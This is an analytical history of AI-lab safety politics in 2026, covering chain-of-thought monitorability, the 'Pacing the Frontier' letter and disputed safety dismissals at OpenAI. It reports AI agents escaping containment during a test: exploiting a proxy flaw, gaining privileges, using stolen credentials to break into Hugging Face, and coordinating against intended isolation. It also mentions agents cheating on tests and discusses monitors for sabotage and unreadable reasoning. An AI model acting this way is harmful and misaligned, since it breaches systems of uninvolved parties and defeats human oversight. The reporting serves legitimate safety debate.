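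Whether OpenAI also broke a norm of restraint depends on which norm its critics had in mind. The paper sets no red line. It anticipates that a company might choose a less readable architecture, and asks only that the company think about the decision and document it. OpenAI can plausibly say that it did both. Adler and others applied a stricter rule, which Hashim describes as a view that no company should ever sacrifice monitorability for performance. Many safety researchers evidently held that view by 2026, but no lab had agreed to it. The first test for enforcement is whether researchers at rival firms share the norm, and here they shared a concern but had not agreed on what companies should be forbidden to do.

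Outsiders also had great difficulty seeing what OpenAI had done, because labs treat their architectures as trade secrets. Users can test a finished model, but they cannot count its layers or tell how often information passes through them. Without The Information's source, outsiders might have learned about recurrent depth only when OpenAI chose to disclose it. California's SB 53 does not protect a leak of this kind to a newspaper. Outsiders also could not check Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, because OpenAI has never published that model's architecture either.

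Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the leak, suggests a way around the secrecy. Companies would report each model's opaque serial depth, a measure proposed at Google DeepMind of the longest chain of reasoning a model can carry out without writing anything readable, and an outside evaluator would verify the figure. Interviews with staff might be enough to verify it without seeing the architecture, if staff could also report false statements to the evaluator. The reports would cover released products and internal prototypes at least about as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. The proposal would let researchers at other labs see a breach early, but it depends on companies agreeing to take part.

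Cost was the largest obstacle, because the new design was expected to make the product cheaper at a time when customers wanted that. The most prominent critics probably embarrassed OpenAI, but they worked for non-profits or for themselves, so they could not withdraw their labour from the company.

The timing made enforcement even harder, because OpenAI had already developed the model when the report appeared. Suppose the safeguard in the two-lab game is a readable architecture, and a lab has already trained its model without one. Restoring the safeguard would mean giving up the gain of 1 and paying for a second training run, which might cost another 2. Staff or outsiders would then need to impose a penalty above 3, instead of 1, to change the lab's decision.

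### A proposed agreement between the labs

Some researchers tried to turn the mild norm of 2025 into a commitment binding every lab. The best public record of the attempt is an online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. It opened with a proposal that labs use a model internally only if tests showed that it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use the chain of thought or any other method the lab used in practice. If a model failed, the lab would have to improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to read. The labs might begin with something weaker, such as a joint statement or a request that governments legislate.

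Evan Hubinger of Anthropic probably made the proposal, and Balesni probably wrote the main reply, judging by the list of comments in *evhub's Shortform*, Hubinger's page on the forum LessWrong. If so, two of the 2025 paper's authors were working out in public what its norm should require.

The reply favoured a rule against the architecture itself. Under a rule based on test results, staff would have to argue again with every model about whether the tests were fair, after their colleagues had spent months building it and when the company badly wanted to use it. Management would lean towards approval. Tests also cover only known kinds of misbehaviour. The harm might not be obvious in the first model with a new design and might appear only as a faster decline over several generations, by which time the lab would find it very hard to go back.

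The proposer answered that a lab would more readily drop a design once there was clear evidence against it. That is a fair point about persuasion, since a company that gives up a promising technique accepts a certain loss for an uncertain benefit. But the Astra episode supports the case against waiting. By the time outsiders had something definite to object to, OpenAI would have had to discard an expensive model to satisfy them.

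Another participant noted that the most worrying architectures can be defined precisely, so an evaluator could check whether a lab had used one. However, a ban on them would not address models that become harder to monitor for other reasons. A rule based on test results would cover every cause, but labs could dispute the results. The reply suggested adopting both rules, or having labs publish their results and let a third party check the methods. No lab is publicly known to have accepted any of these proposals, and it is unclear how far the idea got inside the companies.

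### Reporting to the European Union

Reporting has become more of an obligation. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the evaluation and reporting that the 2025 paper called for into a filing to the AI Office, which supervises developers of such models. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. But a company that has signed must answer to a regulator, and misleading the regulator is riskier than leaving a gap in a system card.

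A filing does less to solve the enforcement problem than a public report would. Officials in Brussels may learn from it that a model is harder to monitor, but researchers at competing labs cannot read it. A lab could also tell the AI Office about a less readable design and still use it. Something similar happened with the labs' safety frameworks, as governments helped make publication routine while the promise to stop disappeared.

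### Whether any lab chose the decline

OpenAI's defenders can argue that nobody decided to make AI reasoning less readable. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and the November study supports this because it linked better initial training to more unwritten reasoning. Initial training teaches a model to predict text, and perplexity measures how poorly the model does so. Every lab tries to reduce perplexity, and draganover found a strong correlation between lower perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain of thought. If this is right, models with conventional architectures will also become harder to monitor as they improve, and Astra's critics were blaming one design for a general trend.

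The argument explains the trend well, but it is a weaker excuse for the labs than it seems. OpenAI chose recurrent depth, and its own study found that some architectural changes make the problem worse. Labs may also be able to slow the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) reports that training models specifically to be monitorable worked even on models whose monitorability had already fallen. It is not yet known whether the improvement survives further training. If it does, a lab that lets monitorability fall will have chosen not to spend the resources needed to preserve it.

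Some outsiders would not allow labs to trade readability for capability. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter maintain that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". If better prediction alone makes models harder to read, and neither training nor new monitoring tools can compensate, labs could satisfy that principle only by slowing the development of more capable models. That would be a much greater sacrifice than giving up recurrent depth, and one which the 2025 paper did not propose.

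## Pacing the Frontier: the cross-lab letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement asking the American government to help make an AI slowdown possible, though they did not want any lab to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request within hours. Many of the signatories set the pace of work at those companies, which gave the statement weight but also led critics to ask why they needed the government's help.

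### Three earlier letters

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier. The list eventually passed 30,000 names, but few of the prominent signatories worked at a leading lab. No lab announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

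That May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it. The statement named a priority but no action, so they could sign without changing anything at their companies. It probably helped put extreme risks on the agenda of the British summit that November.

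Over 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had asked for much more in a September 2024 letter, which urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against severe harms. Anthropic had concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so many of the signatories were contradicting their own employers over a law that would bind those companies. Newsom vetoed the bill about three weeks later.

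### The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's call for a brake

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, a week before the new statement appeared. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software, and had made the models less likely to refuse such work. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, gained extra privileges and reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face in search of solutions to the test.

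Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to the test. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

On 4 June, before the break-in, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It also became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

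The incident probably led more people to sign the letter, but it is unlikely to have prompted it. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. It would have been hard to agree a text with rival companies and then collect more than a thousand names in a week.

### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. Society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

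They did not define those tools. Technical tools might include ways to check how much computing power a lab devotes to automated research, and governance tools might include rules about who can order a slowdown and when. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more openness inside the United States about training, internal use of models and the pace of progress.

The letter's vagueness helped attract signatures. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, credited the organisers with separating preparation for a slowdown from the slowdown itself, and with choosing "pace" over "pause" or "stop". People could sign without accepting any particular view of extinction.

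The signatories had different views of pacing. Dean Ball of OpenAI imagined a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still faster than today's. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one in a crisis.

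Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed the request but thought the text played down the danger. He would have preferred it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that wording but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories.

### Who signed

The executives who signed came from several competing labs. Anthropic's included Dario Amodei and the co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Ilya Sutskever. Neither Altman nor Hassabis was among the executives at the top of the list.

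*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list, showed 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories on the first day. The table combines those figures with the companies' responses and with estimates by the researcher Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz. Another 18 signatories worked elsewhere, for example at Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's start-up.

| Company | Signatures on the first day | Approximate share of staff | Company's response |
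|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Did not immediately reply to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Declined to comment |

The shares are rough. Trask used slightly later signature counts and took workforce sizes from LinkedIn. The Google figure divides signatories from the whole company by about 10,200 staff, far fewer than Google employs, so the true share was much lower. The responses come from ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which carried CNN's report.

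Employees of the two companies that endorsed the statement were more likely to sign it. They may have felt safer signing, or the most worried researchers may have chosen to work at Anthropic. The figures cannot separate these explanations. About 800 Google employees signed the February letter on military AI, four times as many as signed the July letter, even though the February signatories were asking Google to turn down a customer. At OpenAI, 330 people signed in July and only about 100 in February. Google's staff do not seem to have been especially afraid to sign letters. Either more of them cared about military uses than about runaway research, or more of them heard about the February letter.

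Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. No Chinese lab is listed among those with senior signatories either. The statement therefore brought together people at several labs that were already discussing a slowdown, but left out some of the competitors they feared most.

### What a public letter adds to private agreement

John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

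Because the list of signatories is public, each signatory can see the other names and knows that everyone else can see them too. Private conversations seldom achieve this. If a researcher at OpenAI tells a friend at Anthropic that a slowdown may be necessary, the two learn each other's views but not those of a thousand colleagues. Even if all 642,411 possible pairs of the 1,134 signatories had talked, nobody would have known that all the other pairs had.

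Common knowledge would not solve the two-lab game from the first section, because each lab does better by skipping the safeguard whatever its rival does, even if it trusts that rival completely. But suppose racing ahead also endangers the lab that does it, so that the payoff for skipping while the rival keeps the safeguard is 2 instead of 4. Each lab then prefers to keep the safeguard if its rival does (3 rather than 2) and to skip it if its rival skips (1 rather than 0).

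The decision then depends on trust. If a lab thinks its rival will keep the safeguard with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 3*p* on average, and skipping it is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping it is better when *p* is greater than one half, so a letter that raised each lab's estimate from 40% to 60% would lead both labs to keep the safeguard, even with no penalty for skipping it.

Nobody knows whether the labs mainly lack confidence in one another or whether a lab would cheat even if it trusted its rivals. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved, and that could work if the problem is mainly a lack of confidence. If a lab would cheat anyway, the labs need someone who can detect and punish cheating, and the request to Washington makes more sense.

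### Thresholds, anonymity and early signatures

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that people's willingness to act can depend on how many others have already acted. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to a letter. In a group of 100 researchers, one might be willing to sign first, another after seeing one name, another after seeing two, and so on up to a researcher who needs to see 99. Each signature would then bring in the next until all 100 had signed.

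Now suppose the researcher who was willing to sign after one other person will sign only after two. The first researcher signs, nobody is willing to go second, and the count stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. An outsider would conclude from the single signature that hardly anyone agreed with the letter, although the group is almost identical to the one in which everybody signed.

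Organisers can avoid this by collecting names before they publish any. In the stalled group, they could promise to publish only if at least three people sign. The researcher who would sign alone and the two who each need two others can then sign safely, because each will appear beside at least two other names. Once those three names are public, the researcher who needs three others will sign, and the rest will follow. *Pacing the Frontier* collected signatures in a similar way on a larger scale. Bloomberg reported that the letter was circulating before its release, and nobody had to be seen as its only signatory.

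Anonymous signing lowers people's thresholds. Someone who would sign by name only after two colleagues had signed might sign anonymously after one, which would be enough to restart the stalled group if others counted the anonymous signature. About 24% of the first-day signatories withheld their names, compared with six of the 13 people behind the Right to Warn letter in 2024. But an anonymous signature does little to persuade a researcher who is waiting for a particular friend or manager to sign. The executives' names probably reassured more people, since an employee at Anthropic had little to fear from signing the same statement as the chief executive.

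The number of signatories kept rising after publication. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324 on 2 August, and Clark later put the number at about 1,337, 18% more than on the first day. If thousands of employees had only been waiting for enough others to sign first, many of them should have signed after seeing a public list of more than 1,100 people. Most of those who did not sign were probably unaware of the letter, unconvinced by it, or worried about something that a long list could not fix.

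### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI repeatedly slowed some of its work that summer and autumn. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the later pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said frontier training now runs without live internet access.

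The letter appears to have had little to do with these decisions. The first and last pauses followed OpenAI's failures to contain its own models, and the company acted alone, without the international tools its employees had requested. At most, the letter made a pause easier to explain to investors and staff, since OpenAI had already agreed that the world might need one.

The pauses also show that a lab can sometimes slow down on its own despite competition. OpenAI could pause for under two weeks without losing its place, though the same would not be true of a six-month pause. An accident can also change the incentives. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. Such consequences have the same effect as the staff penalty in the original two-lab game.

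The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving took this argument further in an August comment, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He thought frontier research had become so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone to continue, and that if one lab stopped, others could stop more easily. Mowshowitz was not yet persuaded, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

### Congress and the state legislators

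Politicians soon drew on the letter. Representative Ted Lieu linked it to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders told Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button". He demanded that the companies pause and threatened action in the Senate if they did not.

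Sanders overstated the request, since the scientists had asked for tools that might one day make a pause possible. He also quoted Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company had already withdrawn. Still, the letter gave him a warning from the companies' own chief scientists, which outside critics could not provide. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter who sometimes speaks to policymakers commented that such signals make it politically safer for policymakers to act.

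It is harder to say that the letter caused any legislation, because politicians were also reacting to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI laws urged the labs to agree on a pacing arrangement among themselves, and referred to agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

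The letter did put the idea of pacing into the companies' own proposals, or at least gave it a name. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include a speed limit on automated research and outside evaluators who work inside the labs with employee-like access. Such evaluators could notice a breach much earlier than researchers at a rival company could.

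### The antitrust suit

An arrangement among the labs themselves, which the state legislators wanted, carries a legal risk. In September Amodei urged companies in his first essay to slow frontier development, and other major developers supported the call, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported.

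American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a good motive is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not compete on price because cheap work might endanger the public. The subscribers must still prove that the companies made an agreement. Executives do not make one by separately reaching the same opinion, even if they state that opinion in public.

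Courts also protect competitors who jointly petition the government, even for a law that would restrict competition. The July signatories addressed their request to Washington, so they faced much less legal risk than companies that negotiated a slowdown in private. The choice of defendants in the suit also matches the September statements more closely than the letter. SpaceXAI was sued although none of its staff were on the list of signatories, and Meta was not sued although its chief scientist had signed.

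Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the voluntary mechanisms Schulman hoped for. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The economist Samuel Hammond had proposed using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts on a formal exemption. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

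### Whether the letter binds the people who signed it

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded bluntly to the letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." Amodei could have ordered a short pause at Anthropic, as OpenAI did. During a long pause, Anthropic could have lost customers and researchers to a lab that kept going. But Amodei and the other signatories gave up nothing by signing, because the letter set no date, limit or condition that would require a company to slow down.

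OpenAI's conduct supports the objection. In August, weeks after endorsing the letter, it invoked the "critical" threshold in its safety framework for Astra and locked the model down. Altman still intended to release Astra soon, according to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI later did. The company had also signed a letter in favour of open-weight models in the same fortnight. A pacing agreement would be harder to enforce if developers around the world could freely copy and improve powerful models, though supporting both is not strictly contradictory.

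An executive's signature does not commit the rest of the company either. Meta's chief scientist signed the letter's request to prepare for slowing down. On the day it appeared, Zuckerberg, who controlled Meta, promoted broadly available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Some critics suspected the large labs of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That motive is possible, but it is more plausible for the labs than for the hundreds of ordinary employees who signed.

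Another reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter pointed out that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Much of the management had signed this one. With executives' signatures, the letter reached the White House and the Senate more easily but was less useful for challenging those executives.

In the November essay, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland and colleagues want the labs to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei's position does not break the July statement, which asked only for the means to slow down. If governments develop those means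 and a signatory's company refuses to use them, its staff will have a much stronger complaint.

They would need to be willing to act on it. The signatories did not threaten to resign or refuse work if Washington or their own companies ignored them. At least four had left their labs by the end of the autumn: Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch of Google, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed.

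## A resignation at Anthropic and three dismissals at OpenAI, autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon and Jasmine Wang became public critics in different ways. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly explained why. Three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had pressed for stricter safety practices from inside the company. Coxon could speak freely but did not accuse any lab of breaking a particular rule. The three dismissed from OpenAI knew a great deal about particular models and incidents, but much of it was confidential.

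### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry because neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

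Coxon's argument was narrower than the slogan. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

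Current colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who had called xAI's release of Grok 4 reckless in 2025, wrote that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

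This time Marks was criticising an industry that included his own employer. But neither colleague risked much, because Anthropic's leaders say similar things. Dario Amodei told an Axios conference in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly.

Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That is more accurate for a group at the frontier labs than for AI researchers as a whole, since the median researcher in the 2023 survey was much less pessimistic.

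When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he could point to a broken promise of computing power. Coxon had no such promise to cite, because no lab had promised not to build self-improving AI and Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause. He complained instead that the labs had accepted too weak a norm. That may well be true, but it left Anthropic with no specific breach to admit or correct.

Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Associated Press. It had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". That same month, Amodei published his first essay urging the labs to slow down, though it is unclear whether Coxon's posts influenced it.

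Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Solender, so he had not yet earned most of those shares. Any harm to the company is harder to find. Its stock market listing two months later raised a record sum.

### What lawmakers did next

Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, and many promoted ideas they already had. Representative Ted Lieu pushed his kill-switch bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support a single bill.

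The House's Republican leaders did not share this urgency. They gave no sign of planning a broad AI law, and the chamber had only four working days left before the November elections. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Democrats won both chambers in November, so those who promised to act in 2027 will have the chance, though Transformer pointed out that strong AI legislation would still need President Trump's signature.

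Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). The council was considering a package of AI bills.

### How the dismissals came about

Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitorability, and both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three researchers say she also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

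OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began after The Information revealed Astra's design on 1 September. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account of what followed. OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, who had been one of Astra's harshest critics. It found that they had set messages in those chats to disappear.

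OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. A week later Korbak and colleagues published a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, and the company replied the next day. The table sets out the two accounts. The researchers' account comes from that letter, their posts on X, and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
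|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; safety concerns and speaking out played no part | Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests |
| Korbak's contact with METR | OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR | OpenAI told Korbak, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job |
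| Balesni's contact with other companies and safety groups | No details given | OpenAI told Balesni he spoke too much to outside safety groups; board members and executives knew of his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | No details given | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
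| The leak to The Information | No public accusation | They were not the source, do not know who was, and had no motive, because the article harmed their work on limits across companies |

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. Its public statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), referred to "a thorough investigation". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no further detail. OpenAI has not published the policies, described the information, or explained what harm the disclosures did. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned architecture.

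OpenAI may have decent reasons for this silence. Describing a leaked design would leak it again, and employers seldom discuss individual dismissals in detail. The researchers have not published the messages either, and may be unable to if the messages disappeared as intended. Outsiders can infer very little about what was in the chats from the use of disappearing messages, since people use them to hide misconduct but many also use them as an ordinary precaution in case somebody steals their phone.

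The two accounts may also be less contradictory than they look. Suppose Balesni sent Greenblatt a note about unreadable architectures with every technical detail removed. He could sincerely say that he had shared nothing confidential, and a security officer could just as sincerely say that the note confirmed what OpenAI was working on. Their disagreement would be about who decides what is sensitive, rather than about the facts.

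The weakest part of OpenAI's account is its claim that the policies were clear. The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was writing its internal policies as it went along. That is plausible, since no lab had dealt with such an incident before. Unsettled policies would explain some of Korbak's conduct better than Balesni's, whose work with other companies was a longer project.

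### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before, in April 2024, when it fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the attempt to remove Sam Altman five months earlier.

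Aschenbrenner gave his own account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discussed at length. He said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, after checking it for sensitive material, and that such sharing was normal at the company. He also said he had earlier sent board members a memo saying OpenAI's defences against theft were poor, and that the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. As in 2026, the company said a safety researcher had leaked information, while the researcher described an ordinary request for feedback.

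The senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in early 2026 had opposed the launch of erotica on ChatGPT. She had also warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

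OpenAI may have had good cause for each dismissal. A company with thousands of employees will dismiss some for cause, including some who work on safety. But the remaining staff can't examine the evidence, so they have to judge their own risk from the public pattern, which by October 2026 was six contested dismissals in 30 months. Wang urged them to take a stand and warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, but nothing like the revolt of November 2023 followed.

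### Promises to let evaluators in

The dismissals came as the labs were promising outsiders more access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access. Critics thought that was too little, and in September Rep. Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation, according to his office. He complained that OpenAI had refused to release the agents' logs. He also wrote that Anthropic had not told him how many times its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

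Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices. On 12 September Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI on 29 September, two days before the dismissals. The accord contained four voluntary commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". One was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

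*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, portrays OpenAI as hypocritical for promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for doing so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and Turner had resigned from DeepMind that summer. They have a point, but a company can invite auditors in without allowing every employee to send them whatever seems useful. A bank, for example, gives its auditors access to its accounts but still forbids staff to discuss clients with them outside the audit.

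The dismissals could nevertheless make the audits worse. METR can look only at what it knows to ask about, and it learns that largely from people like Korbak. If his successor sends every answer through a lawyer, METR will learn less, even with the same formal access. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing its work with METR. There is no sign that the work has ended. In early December, Reuters reported a White House announcement that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

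### The letter from House Democrats

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had removed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

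The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors, when run on a replay of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If so, better monitoring might have stopped the breach, and the two employees were right to press for it. They had raised the problem internally, as companies prefer, but had failed to get it fixed.

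The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to maintain the pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI later said that the pause had ended on 1 October, four weeks before they wrote, so even members of Congress had outdated information about what the company was doing.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, and it is unclear whether OpenAI gave any. They were in the minority and could not compel a reply, but Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January. California's attorney general already has this power and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, but that inquiry concerned cybersecurity incidents and might not cover how OpenAI treated the three researchers.

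They probably cannot rely on whistleblower law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock added that this did not settle whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

### When talking to colleagues counts as a leak

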